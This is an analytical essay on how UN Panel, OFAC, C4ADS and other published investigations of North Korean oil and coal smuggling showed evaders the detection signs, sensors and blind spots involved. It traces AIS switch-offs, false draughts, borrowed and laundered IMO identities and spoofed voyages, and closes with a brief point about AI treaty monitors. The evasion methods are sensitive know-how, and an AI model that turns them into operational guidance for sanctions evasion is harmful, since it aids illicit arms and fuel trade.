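# How published ship-tracking reports changed North Korean sanctions evasion, and what that implies for AI treaty monitors

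## The sanctions, the ships and the investigators

North Korea has no proven oil reserves and only a small refining industry, so it depends on fuel from abroad. Coal has long been one of its main exports. The United Nations Security Council had been adding sanctions since the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and in 2017 it restricted both trades, but ships kept carrying the oil and coal. Over the following years, UN experts, governments and private researchers investigated how the smugglers did it and published their findings in unusual detail, including ship names, dated positions and satellite photographs.

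### What the Security Council banned in 2017

North Korea conducted its sixth nuclear test in September 2017 and launched about twenty ballistic missiles that year. The Council adopted four resolutions in response, three of which govern North Korea's trade at sea.

On 5 August 2017, the UN Security Council banned North Korean coal exports in resolution 2371. They had previously been capped at about $401 million a year. In September, resolution 2375 banned ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels, whatever the cargo. In these transfers, two vessels exchange cargo at sea, usually while lying side by side. Legitimate oil traders use them routinely, but they also let a sanctioned country's tankers load without entering a foreign port. In December, after North Korea launched a new intercontinental missile, resolution 2397 capped the country's annual imports at 500,000 barrels of refined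 petroleum (diesel, petrol and similar products) and 4 million barrels of crude oil.

A cap is harder to police than a ban. North Korean coal at a foreign port after August 2017 is a breach on its face, but a tanker at a North Korean pier may be there lawfully, so someone has to add up the barrels to tell whether the cap has been exceeded. China and Russia report their fuel sales to the Council's sanctions committee, but smugglers don't report theirs. The resulting dispute takes up the opening pages of *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), a report by the UN Panel of Experts, which then investigated breaches for the Council. The United States had counted at least 148 illicit tanker deliveries between 1 January and 18 August 2018, and argued that even tankers one-third full would have carried far more than the cap allowed. Russia answered that the deliveries on the official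 tally were still below the limit, and that the American figures were too fragmentary to act on. The Panel wrote that it lacked definitive evidence of a breach, though it saw illegal transfers becoming more frequent. A case against a single ship, with dates and pictures, was much harder to dismiss than these disputed totals.

### One cargo, from port to terminal

The Lighthouse Winmore was among the first tankers investigators caught after the September ban, and its voyage shows the basic method. The UN Panel of Experts' 2018 report, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, describes the voyage.

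A company registered in the Marshall Islands chartered the ship through a broker in Singapore. It also obtained three large fenders for the charter, which the Panel took as evidence of the company's intent, since fenders are cushions that keep two hulls apart when ships lie side by side. The Lighthouse Winmore flew the flag of Hong Kong. A ship flies the flag of the place where it is registered, and the law of that place, the flag state, governs the ship at sea. Owners may register a ship in a country with which they have no other tie, under a "flag of convenience", and many choose a register that supervises lightly. If that register removes the ship, they can look for another.

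In October 2017 the tanker left Yeosu, South Korea, with papers for 14,094 metric tons of marine diesel and a stated destination of Taichung, Taiwan. It sailed south but never went to Taichung, and a few days before the transfer the crew switched off its AIS.

AIS, the Automatic Identification System, is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed to other ships and to the coast. It exists mainly to prevent collisions. International rules require every ship of 300 gross tonnage or more on an international voyage to carry one and keep it running. Commercial firms collect the broadcasts through coastal receivers and satellites and sell the resulting tracks, which have become the chief tool for following smugglers. Because AIS is self-reported, a crew that is being watched can turn it off or send false information. Investigators call sailing with the transponder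 off "going dark".

On 19 October the Lighthouse Winmore passed diesel to a North Korean tanker, the Sam Jong 2, and then returned to Yeosu. South Korea detained it there the following month.

The Panel's 2019 report describes brokers and ships' crews arranging transfers over WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In one case the parties exchanged coordinates instead of a ship's name, and the receiving crew sent a photograph of the last four digits of a banknote to prove they were the right customer.

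The law also makes such meetings easier. Under resolution 2397, a state must seize and inspect a ship in its port if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it may do so in its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The exclusive economic zone extends beyond them, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources there, but it has no general right to police passing ships and ordinarily needs the flag state's consent to board a foreign tanker. Two tankers can therefore meet in the zone, close to a supply port but largely out of reach of the port's authorities.

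The last leg usually ends at Nampo, on North Korea's west coast. Satellite images in the 2019 report show tankers mooring at offloading buoys and pumping their fuel through underwater pipelines to the terminal. S&P Global's *Oil Tanker Seized by U.S. Authorities for Illegal North Korean Trade* (2021) reports that the North Korean tanker Saebyol took on oil worth $1.5 million from a ship called the Courageous in 2019 and eventually unloaded at Nampo.

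A foreign tanker can also deliver fuel directly to North Korea. *Black Gold* (Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, 2021) describes a relay in which a large tanker, the "mothership", loads openly at a regional port and waits offshore. A smaller tanker takes on fuel from it and sails to North Korea. Sometimes a third vessel carries the fuel between the two. The mothership never goes near a North Korean port, and its paperwork at the loading berth can look ordinary. Port records show one mothership loading 36,200 tons of diesel at Mailiao, Taiwan, before it met a tanker called the Diamond 8 on 1 May 2020.

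An earlier voyage by the Diamond 8 shows how researchers piece a delivery together:

| Date in 2020 | What the evidence shows | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Lying empty at Ningde, on the Chinese coast | Satellite image |
| 16 February | Close to a large Panama-flagged tanker southwest of Kaohsiung, Taiwan | AIS |
| 20 February | Signal stops in the Yellow Sea | AIS |
| 23 February | Outside Nampo, low in the water and so probably loaded | Satellite image |
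| 27 February | At the Nampo oil terminal | Satellite image |

Investigators inferred the transfer from two AIS tracks that came together. The arrival at Nampo is much more certain because it rests on independent observation, meaning evidence they gathered without relying on the ship. Byrne and colleagues estimate that about eight full loads from this tanker would use up North Korea's annual allowance under the cap.

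To build a case like this, investigators must match records of the same ship, and two numbers are more reliable for this than its name. The Diamond 8, for example, was the Angel 22 until 2016 and the Royal Ace in 2017. The IMO number, named after the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, stays with a ship for life, even when its name, owner or flag changes. The MMSI, or maritime mobile service identity, is the nine-digit number that the ship's radio equipment broadcasts. The flag registry issues it, so a ship that changes flag gets a new one. RUSI, a London research institute, keeps a database of North Korean sanctions evasion that OpenSanctions republishes, and its entry for the Diamond 8 lists three flags and three MMSIs, at least one of them false. Investigators who track a ship by its MMSI alone can lose it when it changes flag, but they can find it again if they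 have its true IMO number.

### Who was watching

The Security Council created the Panel of Experts in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. Its members, up to eight at a time, included American, South Korean, Chinese and Russian experts. The panel had no patrol ships or satellites, and worked from commercial tracking services and from images and tips that governments passed to it. It also wrote to shipowners, registries and oil traders, many of whom never replied. One ship manager replied that his tanker had used its oil hoses only to give a North Korean vessel drinking water.

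The Panel reported twice a year and published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. Because its membership was mixed, Russia and China could keep violations by their own companies out of the published text, and did, as 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* explains. But findings that survived their objections were harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. The unpublished material was not safe either. The Panel's 2018 report described a long hacking campaign against its members, and Microsoft linked one of the attacks to a group associated with a state.

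In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. That October, eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): the United States, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), alleges that Russia vetoed the renewal to stop scrutiny of its own arms purchases from North Korea. The MSMT's members are hardly neutral, but the timing is consistent with the allegation, since the Panel had begun to investigate those purchases and covered them in its last report.

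The Team works outside the UN, using its members' own information and open sources. It has published three reports. None is mainly about oil or coal smuggling at sea, although the first touches on the oil that North Korean tankers have fetched from a Russian port since 2024. The latest, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared in September (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name). Before publishing it, the Team notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond.

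The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has weaker standing than the Panel had. Some Council members appear to feel that it lacks the authority that a Council mandate would give it, according to *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council. North Korea calls the team a "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026). The eleven governments and the European Union answered such attacks in late October with a joint statement backing continued monitoring, which North Korea dismissed, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The sanctions remain in force. The Council's sanctions committee had no chair in August 2026 because members could not agree on who should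 chair each committee, but it still amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November, according to the UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

Private investigators did much of the public tracking. C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses data on smuggling and conflict, produced *Black Gold* with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). RUSI also ran a series on North Korean shipping called Project Sandstone, whose sixth report, *The Phantom Fleet*, follows coal ships into Chinese waters. NK Pro is the specialist research arm of the news outlet NK News, and both were still operating in September 2026. NK News staff sometimes saw the Panel's findings early. NK News' *North Korean tankers skipping COVID quarantine to deliver oil*, for example, draws on a Panel report that the UN had not yet released.

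These groups practise open-source investigation, which is research using material that anyone can obtain or buy. *Black Gold* draws on AIS records from commercial trackers, images from satellite companies, port records and company registers. The researchers also used the Panel's earlier publications to identify tankers, and they thanked its former coordinator, Hugh Griffiths, for his help. The Panel took many of its ship tracks from Windward, one of the firms that supplied data for *Black Gold*. Smugglers could read all of these reports, and little prevented them from buying the same tracking data to see how their own ships appeared in it.

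Investigators who explained how they had caught one ship may have taught the operators of other ships how to hide. The designers of monitors for international AI agreements must also decide whether detection methods should be public. Publishing them would let other governments judge whether an accusation is sound, but a government that means to cheat could read them too.

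## What the published reports gave away

Investigators usually started with something odd in a ship's AIS record. They then looked for a satellite image from that time and place, checked that it showed the ship they suspected, and traced the people behind the ship. They published most of these steps, often with dates, so a smuggler who read the reports could see which mistake had led to each discovery.

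### From a missing signal to an owner

The Zhi Kun 7, a cargo ship flying Fiji's flag, had declared the Russian port of Posyet as its destination when its AIS signal stopped on 9 April 2017. The signal returned on 14 April, as the ship reached Nakhodka, also in Russia. The UN Panel of Experts explained in its 2018 report that such gaps were suspicious because the ships took a long time to cover the distance between the two signals and often reappeared with a deeper draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The Zhi Kun 7's draught had grown from 4.4 to 6.5 metres. Crews type this figure into the AIS themselves, but they must report it before entering port, so a crew that has loaded in secret must either reveal the extra weight or lie. An unnamed government supplied an image of the ship at Wonsan, in North Korea, and the Panel concluded that it had loaded coal there on 12 April.

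A satellite image seldom shows a ship's name legibly, so investigators have to recognise the ship by its shape. *Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo et al., 2021), a C4ADS report on ships with false identities, explains that they often rely on length and breadth. The UN Panel of Experts used length in its 2023 report. A tanker called the New Konk had stopped transmitting on AIS in mid-April, and on 21 April a ship of similar length appeared in waters where smugglers were known to hand over oil to North Korean tankers. The similar length is only weak evidence that this was the New Konk, since many tankers are about the same size.

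A difference in structure can be more conclusive. In October 2022 a government photographed a North Korean cargo ship with the Myong Sin's IMO number painted on its hull. The Panel compared the two ships and found that the real Myong Sin had a very different superstructure, the part of a ship above the deck.

The Panel turned to company records and letters to the owners last. In February 2023 the Diamond 8, by then a North Korean ship renamed the Nam Dae Bong, met a tanker called the Ever Glory off Taiwan. The Diamond 8 was broadcasting the name Shunli, which had belonged to a ship scrapped in 2021. The Ever Glory's owner told the Panel that the ship had never berthed alongside any Shunli. But a video on social media showed the two ships side by side, and the post's language matched the nationality of the Ever Glory's crew.

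The Panel then compared this owner's answers with those of the company behind the Midas, a tanker that passed on oil in a similar way a month later. Both companies used the same law firm, the same buyer bought both cargoes, and neither could produce substantive records of the transfers, which one company explained by saying that its broker did not know how to use a smartphone. The Panel published a list of these similarities, so anyone preparing the next cover story could see which details to change.

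### What each disclosure was worth to a smuggler

A report could reveal that investigators had caught a ship, which sign gave it away, which sensor detected that sign, and where that sensor has blind spots. Some of these details helped evaders more than others. News of a capture mattered mostly to the ship's own operators, who could stop using its name. The sign was useful to everyone else in the trade. For example, the papers of a coal ship called the Bai Mei 8 said its cargo was Russian, but the UN Panel of Experts published a crew list showing that the crew had joined at Nampo. Other operators could then avoid being caught the same way by keeping Nampo off their crew lists.

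When reports named the sensor, operators learned which record they had to falsify or avoid. The Panel credited Windward beneath its ship tracks in 2018. By 2023 it also credited the satellite companies Planet Labs and Maxar, and Sea-web, S&P Global's ship database.

A blind spot in the tracking was probably the most valuable thing an evader could learn from a report, because it suggested what to do instead. In 2017 North Korean coal ships began unloading at Kholmsk, a Russian port they had rarely visited, and other ships berthed at the same terminal soon afterwards. Tracking data could place both sets of ships at the berth but could not show whose coal the later ships took away, and the UN Panel of Experts wrote only that they might have reloaded North Korean coal under false papers. The Panel described another gap in 2023, when it reported that North Korea was acquiring Chinese coastal ships,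 most of them without IMO numbers, and that commercial data did not show the purchases until North Korea registered the ships. The Panel could identify some of them only once they began transmitting in North Korean waters.

Governments published such details too. Ten days before the Panel's 2018 report, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions, published an advisory, *Sanctions Risks Related to North Korea's Shipping Practices* (2018), for insurers, ship registries and banks, among others. OFAC told them to treat any sign of AIS manipulation as a warning, and told ship operators to verify the other vessel's name, IMO number and flag before a transfer. The advisory's map of the waters where transfers commonly took place also showed smugglers where others would be looking. An annex listed 24 North Korean tankers capable of making transfers,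 although OFAC warned that the names and numbers might change as North Korea disguised its fleet.

The table gives an example of each kind of disclosure from the four publications.

| Publication | Ship | Sign | Sensor or record | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel of Experts, 2018 | Petrel 8, with coal from Taean, North Korea | AIS off from 20 to 27 July 2017; draught up from 4 to 6.9 metres | Windward ship tracks | Tracks cannot show whose coal a ship loads at a shared berth |
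| UN Panel of Experts, 2023 | Nam Dae Bong | Broadcast the name of a scrapped ship | Planet Labs image and Windward track | Coastal ships with no IMO number or past track |
| OFAC, 2018 | 24 tankers, listed for what they could do | Repainted IMO numbers; AIS off near Korea | AIS, through commercial trackers | AIS is compulsory only above certain tonnages and on international voyages |
| Boling and colleagues, 2021 | Kingsway, a tanker under UN sanctions | Two false identities broadcast one IMO number for two days | Windward tracks; Planet Labs and Maxar images | Cheaper AIS transponders do not broadcast an IMO number |

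Some of this was already public. The tonnage rule for AIS is published, and anyone buying a transponder can find out what it broadcasts. But even a smuggler who knew these facts could learn from the reports which of them had frustrated an actual investigation.

### A detection method in print

Boling and colleagues went further than the other publications by teaching the method itself. Writing for police and shipping regulators, they first distinguished three identities that every ship has. The registered identity is the record attached to its IMO number, the digital identity is what it broadcasts over AIS, and the physical identity is what an observer can see or measure. A crew that paints on a new name or broadcasts a false MMSI creates a mismatch that an investigator will notice when comparing the three. Identity laundering is harder to catch because the smugglers obtain an IMO number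 for a ship that does not exist and assign it to a real one, so that the registration papers, AIS signal and painted markings all agree.

To find such ships, the C4ADS researchers looked for one identity that went silent just before another appeared nearby. In one case the new signal began three minutes later and about 300 metres away. They then compared satellite images of the deck from before and after the switch, and checked the ship's length against the length registered for the identity it claimed. They also explained that AIS alone would rarely expose a well-run operation, because the ships involved took care not to use the same identity at the same time. A smuggler could read the chapter as advice to wait longer between signals and to switch identities somewhere more remote.

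But at least some smugglers seem to have known about the length check already. In 2018, three years before *Unmasked* appeared, two tankers swapped false identities. Boling and colleagues suggest that the operators were correcting a mismatch, because one tanker had been using an identity with a length about five metres shorter than its own. Knowing about a check also does not make it easy to defeat. Another tanker, for example, spent 20 months in Bangkok while workers rebuilt its deck. Many regulators lacked the expertise and data to make these comparisons, so they may have had more to learn from the report than the smugglers did.

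### What the investigators held back

The UN Panel of Experts credited many of its images only to a "Member State", meaning a UN member government that it did not name. This concealed which government had supplied an image, but the image still revealed what that government could observe. On 20 January 2018, a North Korean tanker took on oil at night in the East China Sea from the Yuk Tung, whose AIS had been off since 2 January. The Panel published a government photograph of the transfer, so the operators learned that they could be seen at night with AIS off. In 2023, the Panel published another government's list of oil deliveries by a tanker called the Shundlli, with dates and times, although none of the North Korean ships that received the oil had been transmitting. The Panel did not explain how that government knew about the deliveries.

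It also withheld some names in 2023, calling an oil supplier's tanker "Supplier Ship X" and a man with links to several of the companies "Individual A". One footnote cites only "Information held by the Panel". Black boxes and blurring hid people's identities in documents and pictures, whereas the annexes to the 2018 report had included a businessman's identity document and a company's bank details.

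These precautions protected people and governments more than they protected the method. The pseudonym "Supplier Ship X" gave little protection, because the Panel also published the ship's loading port, its approximate loading date and the name of the tanker it met. A reader with access to tracking data could search for a ship that matched. Boling and colleagues were more careful when they reported that seafarers use online forums to share the passcodes for reprogramming AIS transponders. They did not name the forums.

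Secrecy made the evidence less persuasive. According to *Walls and Ladders*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the Panel's 2018 report, Russia commonly refused to investigate a case unless open-source evidence clearly pointed to a breach, and sometimes refused even then. A picture from an unnamed government would hardly meet that standard, while a commercial ship track, which Russian officials could buy themselves, had a better chance of doing so.

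### Who saw the reports before the public

Eight experts, including the Chinese and Russian members, signed the 2018 report. This means the Panel's work was never confined to governments that wanted the sanctions enforced, though it is not evidence that any of the experts leaked. By 2023 the experts' names no longer appeared on the covering letters.

The sanctions committee, which includes every Security Council member, also read the reports early. It received the 2018 report on 1 February, and the UN issued it on 5 March. In 2023 the committee had the text for more than five weeks, from 4 August to 12 September. A leak in that period could have given the operators of a ship identified in the report time to change its name or flag. But it would have told them little about methods that they could not soon read in the published report.

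The UN Panel of Experts also wrote to suspects with questions. It reported that the Ever Glory's owner first claimed the tanker had loaded its diesel north of the Philippines. After further enquiries, the company withdrew that account and confirmed that it had bought the fuel from a trading firm in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Questions this specific show a suspect what the investigators have already found, and the company received them before the report came out.

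Hackers also breached the computer of a member of the UN Panel of Experts on 8 May 2017. The Panel's chair warned UN officials and the sanctions committee that the hackers had sent a file with a highly personalised message, which showed "very detailed insight" into the Panel's current investigations and working methods (Nichols, 2017, *U.N.'s North Korea sanctions monitors hit by 'sustained' cyber attack*). They had targeted members of the committee in a similar way in 2016. The UN discovered further attacks in October 2017 and linked them to the one in May. Based on the strategic nature of the phishing and the choice of emails that the attackers forwarded, the Panel concluded that the campaign amounted to sanctions evasion.

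The Panel did not blame any state for the hacking. North Korea's deputy UN envoy called it "ridiculous" to link his country to it, and in May 2018 North Korea again denied involvement, according to NK News' *Cyber*. There is also no public evidence that the hackers passed what they read to anyone who ran ships. Still, they knew a good deal about how the Panel worked four months before the Security Council banned ship-to-ship transfers, and well before the Panel published its first case under that ban.

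## Silent transponders, false identities and false positions

Ships smuggling for North Korea at first hid mainly by switching off their AIS transponders. By 2018 one tanker was broadcasting another ship's identity, and others had obtained IMO numbers for ships that did not exist. In 2023 two tankers broadcast voyages they never made. These methods overlapped, because operators could keep using old methods after trying new ones. Some methods were in use well before anyone described them in print.

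### Going dark

North Korean ships were switching off their AIS transponders years before the coal and oil restrictions of 2017. The freighter Chong Chon Gang left the Panama Canal for Cuba on 1 June 2013 and kept its AIS off until it returned to the canal on 11 July. During that time it loaded two dismantled MiG-21 fighters, 15 aircraft engines and parts of anti-aircraft missile systems at the Cuban port of Mariel, and covered them with more than 200,000 bags of sugar. The crew also falsified the ship's logs and left Mariel off the list of recent ports that the canal required.

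Switching off the AIS hid the stop at Mariel from anyone following the ship's track, but not the cargo from a search. After Panama stopped the ship, the UN Panel of Experts (2014) reconstructed its route from port certificates and other records on board. The following summer another North Korean freighter, the Mu Du Bong, called at Cuba and then disappeared from commercial tracking for more than a week. King's College London's *UN panel to investigate North Korean cargo ship at Mexican port* noted the resemblance to the earlier voyage.

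Crews also learned when it was risky to turn AIS off. The Jie Shun left the North Korean port of Haeju in July 2016 with parts for about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades hidden under iron ore. It kept its AIS off for most of the voyage towards the Suez Canal but turned it on in busy sea lanes, where other crews might have noticed a freighter without a signal and treated it as a danger. Egypt intercepted the ship that August, and the United Nations (2017) published the Panel's account of the voyage.

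Coal ships used the same method in 2017. They stopped transmitting while they detoured to a North Korean pier. The Zhi Kun 7 loaded at Wonsan this way in April, then changed its identity while it waited at Nakhodka. On 11 May, eight days before it unloaded, it became the Orient Lidu, under the Mongolian flag. It loaded again at Chongjin on 28 May after a similar detour and took that coal to Nanjing, in China.

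Switching off a transponder takes almost no effort, but it leaves a gap in the track that anyone can see afterwards. Some operators tried to make the gap look innocent. After loading coal near Nampo in July 2017, the Petrel 8 docked at Nakhodka for a day without unloading, then returned with the coal to Bayuquan, the Chinese port it had started from. The stop made the coal look Russian. The Cheng Hong waited off the Chinese port of Penglai and reported a deeper draught, as if it had loaded there.

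The Xin Guang Hai's crew took on coal at Songnim, near Nampo, on 31 August 2017, then switched the AIS back on with a draught of zero, which made the ship look empty. They entered a deeper draught off Hong Kong on 18 September and unloaded in Vietnam the next day. The false draught was designed to defeat a draught check, almost six months before the UN Panel of Experts (2018) explained in print why a deeper draught after an AIS gap was suspicious. The Panel found the coal ships' tactics so alike that it suspected North Korea of directing them centrally.

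Despite these tricks, satellite images could still show where a ship had loaded. The Kai Xiang's papers, for instance, listed Nakhodka as its loading port on 31 August 2017, but an image from that day showed it loading at Nampo.

In 2018 the UN Panel of Experts wrote to oil traders, insurers and flag states to propose an "AIS switch-off clause", under which a ship could lose its contract for turning off its transponder. Three of the largest commodity traders told the Panel that they had adopted some form of the clause (UN Panel of Experts, 2019). None of the flag-of-convenience states or insurers that replied was monitoring AIS. A tanker operator that wanted to buy from the stricter traders now had to keep the ship's AIS signal unbroken, and if the ship was already under sanctions, the signal had to carry another ship's identity.

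### Borrowed names and numbers

Changing a ship's identity was also an old practice. In July 2014 the Security Council put Ocean Maritime Management, the company that ran the Chong Chon Gang, on its sanctions list. Eight blacklisted ships, most of them the company's, later changed their names, flags, call signs and MMSIs and left their IMO numbers out of their AIS broadcasts, according to The Maritime Executive's *North Korean ships continue to flout sanctions*. Others kept calling at Russian and Japanese ports without disguise.

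Leaving out a number invites questions, so a false one is more useful. In December 2017 the North Korean tanker Chon Ma San met a foreign tanker in the East China Sea with the name "Whale" painted over its own and "Freetown" over its home port. Its crew had also turned the 3s in its IMO number into 8s, changing 8660313 to 8660818. The last digit of an IMO number is an arithmetic check on the other six, and the altered number happens to pass. But a government photographed the transfer, and the Panel identified the ship despite the paint.

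A false identity painted on a ship deceives only people close enough to read it. To deceive a tracking service, the crew has to change the ship's MMSI. Boling and colleagues explain that this is the only identifier a transponder sends with every position. Tracking services use it to join separate positions into a voyage, so when the number changes, one ship seems to disappear and another to appear. A crew can reprogram the transponder or carry a second one. Boling and colleagues reproduce a photograph of two transponders from a single Chinese cargo ship, each set to a different MMSI.

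A crew that uses another ship's identification number also risks detection, because the real ship may be broadcasting it somewhere else. The operators of the Yuk Tung took this risk in 2018. In March, after a government photographed the tanker's night transfer, the Security Council put it on its sanctions list, which barred it from ports worldwide. By 22 May, it was broadcasting again in the East China Sea as the Maika, supposedly registered in Panama.

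The Yuk Tung, posing as the "Maika", broadcast the IMO number of the Hika, a tanker then at anchor more than 7,000 miles away off Lomé, in West Africa. The two tankers were sister ships, built in the same year to the same design, so a buyer comparing the "Maika" with the Hika's registered details would have found that they matched. The Yuk Tung's crew painted the new name and number on the stern and removed the letters "YT" from the funnel. The Hika had broadcast the name "Mahika" on its last voyage, which made "Maika" look like a one-letter error. The UN Panel of Experts was investigating whether the two ships' owners had worked together.

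No one who was supposed to check the Yuk Tung detected its disguise. On 28 October 2018 the ship took on 57,623 barrels of fuel worth $5.7 million, more than a tenth of North Korea's annual allowance under the UN cap. The fuel came from Hin Leong, a leading Singapore oil trader, and American and Singaporean banks handled the payments. The Panel concluded that Hin Leong had not known whom it was supplying. It also found that no flag state or tracking platform had raised an alert, even though two ships on opposite sides of the world appeared in commercial data with the same IMO number.

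The forgery had other flaws. The Yuk Tung's AIS signal gave its flag as Panama, but its registration certificate, also false, was from Equatorial Guinea. By the day of the transfer, the real Hika had been on a scrapping beach in Bangladesh for nearly three weeks. The Panel discovered this only after a government reported the suspected transfer on 11 November and supplied a picture of it. Once the investigators doubted that the "Maika" was genuine, they quickly confirmed it was false from the duplicate number and the scrapping records.

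The Panel's 2018 report described painted-over names and false IMO numbers about eleven weeks before the Yuk Tung began posing as the Maika. The idea of disguising a ship this way was therefore already public, but no case in that report involved a sister ship or deceived as many companies as the Yuk Tung case.

### IMO numbers for ships that did not exist

Identity laundering gives a smuggler's ship an International Maritime Organization (IMO) number that no other ship is using, which removes the risk of a duplicate signal. IHS Markit, a British-based data company, issued these numbers on the IMO's behalf, relying on photographs and documents that the applicant supplied. An applicant could present an old tanker as newly built, or as a coastal ship that had never needed a number because it had never sailed abroad.

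The earliest reported case linked to North Korea involved the cargo ship Xin Sheng Hai, which had allegedly carried North Korean coal in August and September 2017. On 14 December it stopped broadcasting its identity, and six hours later it reappeared as the Talent Ace, with a new IMO number. The invented ship had the same tonnage as the real one and a building date one year earlier. The ship obtained Togo's flag under the new identity, but South Korea detained it at Gunsan a month after the switch. Documents on board showed how its operators had applied for the new IMO number.

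The Kingsway's new identity lasted far longer. Under its earlier name, Billions No. 18, it had passed fuel to a North Korean tanker on the same day in October 2017 as the Lighthouse Winmore did, and the Security Council put it on the sanctions list that December. In January 2018 Taiwan refused to let the Kingsway and the Twins Bull, a tanker run by the same network, into the port of Kaohsiung. Both ships stopped transmitting and sailed to Singapore, where a satellite image from February shows the Kingsway's grey deck partly repainted green.

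In July the two tankers reappeared on AIS as the Alpha and the Uni Wealth, both supposedly Mongolian. On paper, both had previously belonged to Chinese companies that had never owned another internationally registered ship. Boling and colleagues do not know what the applicants said, but suggest that they may have passed the tankers off as Chinese coastal ships. Later that year the operators swapped the two false identities, apparently to correct the mismatch in length.

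The Twins Bull's false registration failed first. In May 2020 the status of its number in the IMO's records changed to "never existed", and two months later the ship, now under a new Indonesian owner, went back to broadcasting its original number. The Kingsway, whose false number came from the same scheme, sailed on for another year. In January 2021 it anchored for a month off Kaohsiung, the port that had turned it away. South Korea detained it on 6 May 2021, when it came to Busan to change crews.

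The Subblic's operators used a more roundabout method that needed two ships. A Japanese surveillance aircraft had photographed the tanker in February 2018 during a transfer with a North Korean ship, and after the pictures appeared in the media it never again broadcast its own identity. Its new identity came from a tanker with a clean record, the Smooth Sea 28, whose deck had been rebuilt in Bangkok:

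1. In September 2018 the Smooth Sea 28 arrived at the Fujian Yihe shipyard in Ningde, on the Chinese coast. Four days later, according to shipping records, the yard launched a new tanker called the Smooth Sea 22.
2. No new tanker existed. In January 2019 the Smooth Sea 28 began broadcasting as the Smooth Sea 22, which left its own genuine IMO number unused.
3. In March a company called Milyan R bought the Smooth Sea 28 on paper, under the new name Hai Zhou 168. The company's only other ship was the Subblic.
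4. The Hai Zhou 168 began broadcasting again that month. A satellite image from May showed that the ship sending the signal was the Subblic, with its deck newly painted orange.

Milyan R had in effect bought an identity without a ship. For the next two years the Subblic could anchor openly off Taiwan and sail to North Korea under a registered name with no record of smuggling. The identity could also be lent to other ships, and in May 2020 the Xing Ming Yang 888, another tanker that had supplied North Korea, was using it near Kaohsiung. The Subblic used other false names when its usual one was taken. NK Pro found an account of the Subblic's exchange in a draft UN Panel report. Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping* also names the Fujian Yihe yard and reports that ships carrying oil for Venezuela and Iran have used the same technique.

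Little had been published about identity laundering when these schemes began. The Panel's account of how shipowners had deceived the IMO came out in March 2019, eight months after the Kingsway took its first false number and two months after the Smooth Sea 28 gave up its real one. Boling and colleagues did not publish their detailed guide until 9 September 2021, according to Reuters' *Smugglers fake ship identities to evade North Korea sanctions* (2021). By then C4ADS had identified at least 11 ships in such schemes.

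### The New Konk and its false voyage

A ship with a false identity usually still broadcasts its true position, so an analyst can order a satellite image of that spot and see what kind of ship is there. If the ship spoofs its location, the image won't show it, because the ship is somewhere else.

An AIS transponder gets its coordinates from a satellite navigation system such as GPS and broadcasts them with the ship's MMSI. The message contains no proof that the coordinates are real, and tracking services record them as sent. If an operator feeds false coordinates into the transponder, the ship appears to be somewhere else, and a series of false coordinates, each a little further along, looks like a voyage.

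The tanker New Konk had used most of the older disguises before it tried this one. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, by researchers at the University of Sydney and the National University of Singapore, reconstructs its history. The ship was built in Japan in 1991, worked for South Korean firms for years, and was called the Woo Bong in 2012. A photograph taken on 19 June 2019 shows it transferring oil with a tanker called the Vifine. The companies that owned the two ships shared an address in Hong Kong and had registered in the same month.

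That October the New Konk stopped broadcasting its own IMO number and MMSI. In 2020 it used the former MMSI of the Mouson 328, a similar-looking ship that had since received a new one. The UN Panel of Experts recognised the New Konk from its shape and dimensions in satellite images. The researchers call this identity laundering, but under Boling and colleagues' stricter definition it was a borrowed identity, because the New Konk had not obtained a fraudulent IMO number.

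The tanker then went to Fujian Yihe, the yard from the Subblic case, where its deck changed from red to green. The researchers date the visit to late 2020, although their captions date the before and after images to March and April. The tanker left with a new MMSI and the name F.Lonline. By September 2021 it was also using the name Lifan.

In early April 2023, tracking services showed the F.Lonline sailing through the Taiwan Strait into the South China Sea. According to the researchers, its track then jumped back to the East China Sea. But a satellite image showed that the New Konk was in Sansha Bay when the false track began, and images from 8 and 9 April showed it still there. The bay is an inlet near Ningde where tankers supplying North Korea often wait between trips.

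The UN Panel of Experts (2023) found that the New Konk was using a second false identity at the same time. While the F.Lonline seemed to be sailing south, the New Konk set off north as the Lifan, and by mid-April it had stopped transmitting. Another tanker, the Unica, began broadcasting a false voyage under the name Liton at about the same time. A third, the Shundlli, transmitted nearby, then sailed north to Korea Bay with long gaps in its signal. The Panel thought the three had probably coordinated their movements to confuse anyone tracking them.

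The Panel called this the first location spoofing it had identified in North Korean sanctions evasion. There may have been earlier cases, since Reuters, citing Boling and colleagues, had reported in 2021 that suspected smugglers had long broadcast false positions. But Boling and colleagues mentioned only false AIS data, which could mean a false name or number. The technique was already publicly known. The Panel noted earlier cases in Latin American and Middle Eastern waters and cited a September 2022 New York Times article about it.

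Windward credits its own software with picking out the strange tracks. The company has a product to sell, but an odd track is a plausible starting point because realistic voyages are difficult to invent. The Sydney and Singapore researchers note that badly faked voyages sometimes show tankers crossing dry land.

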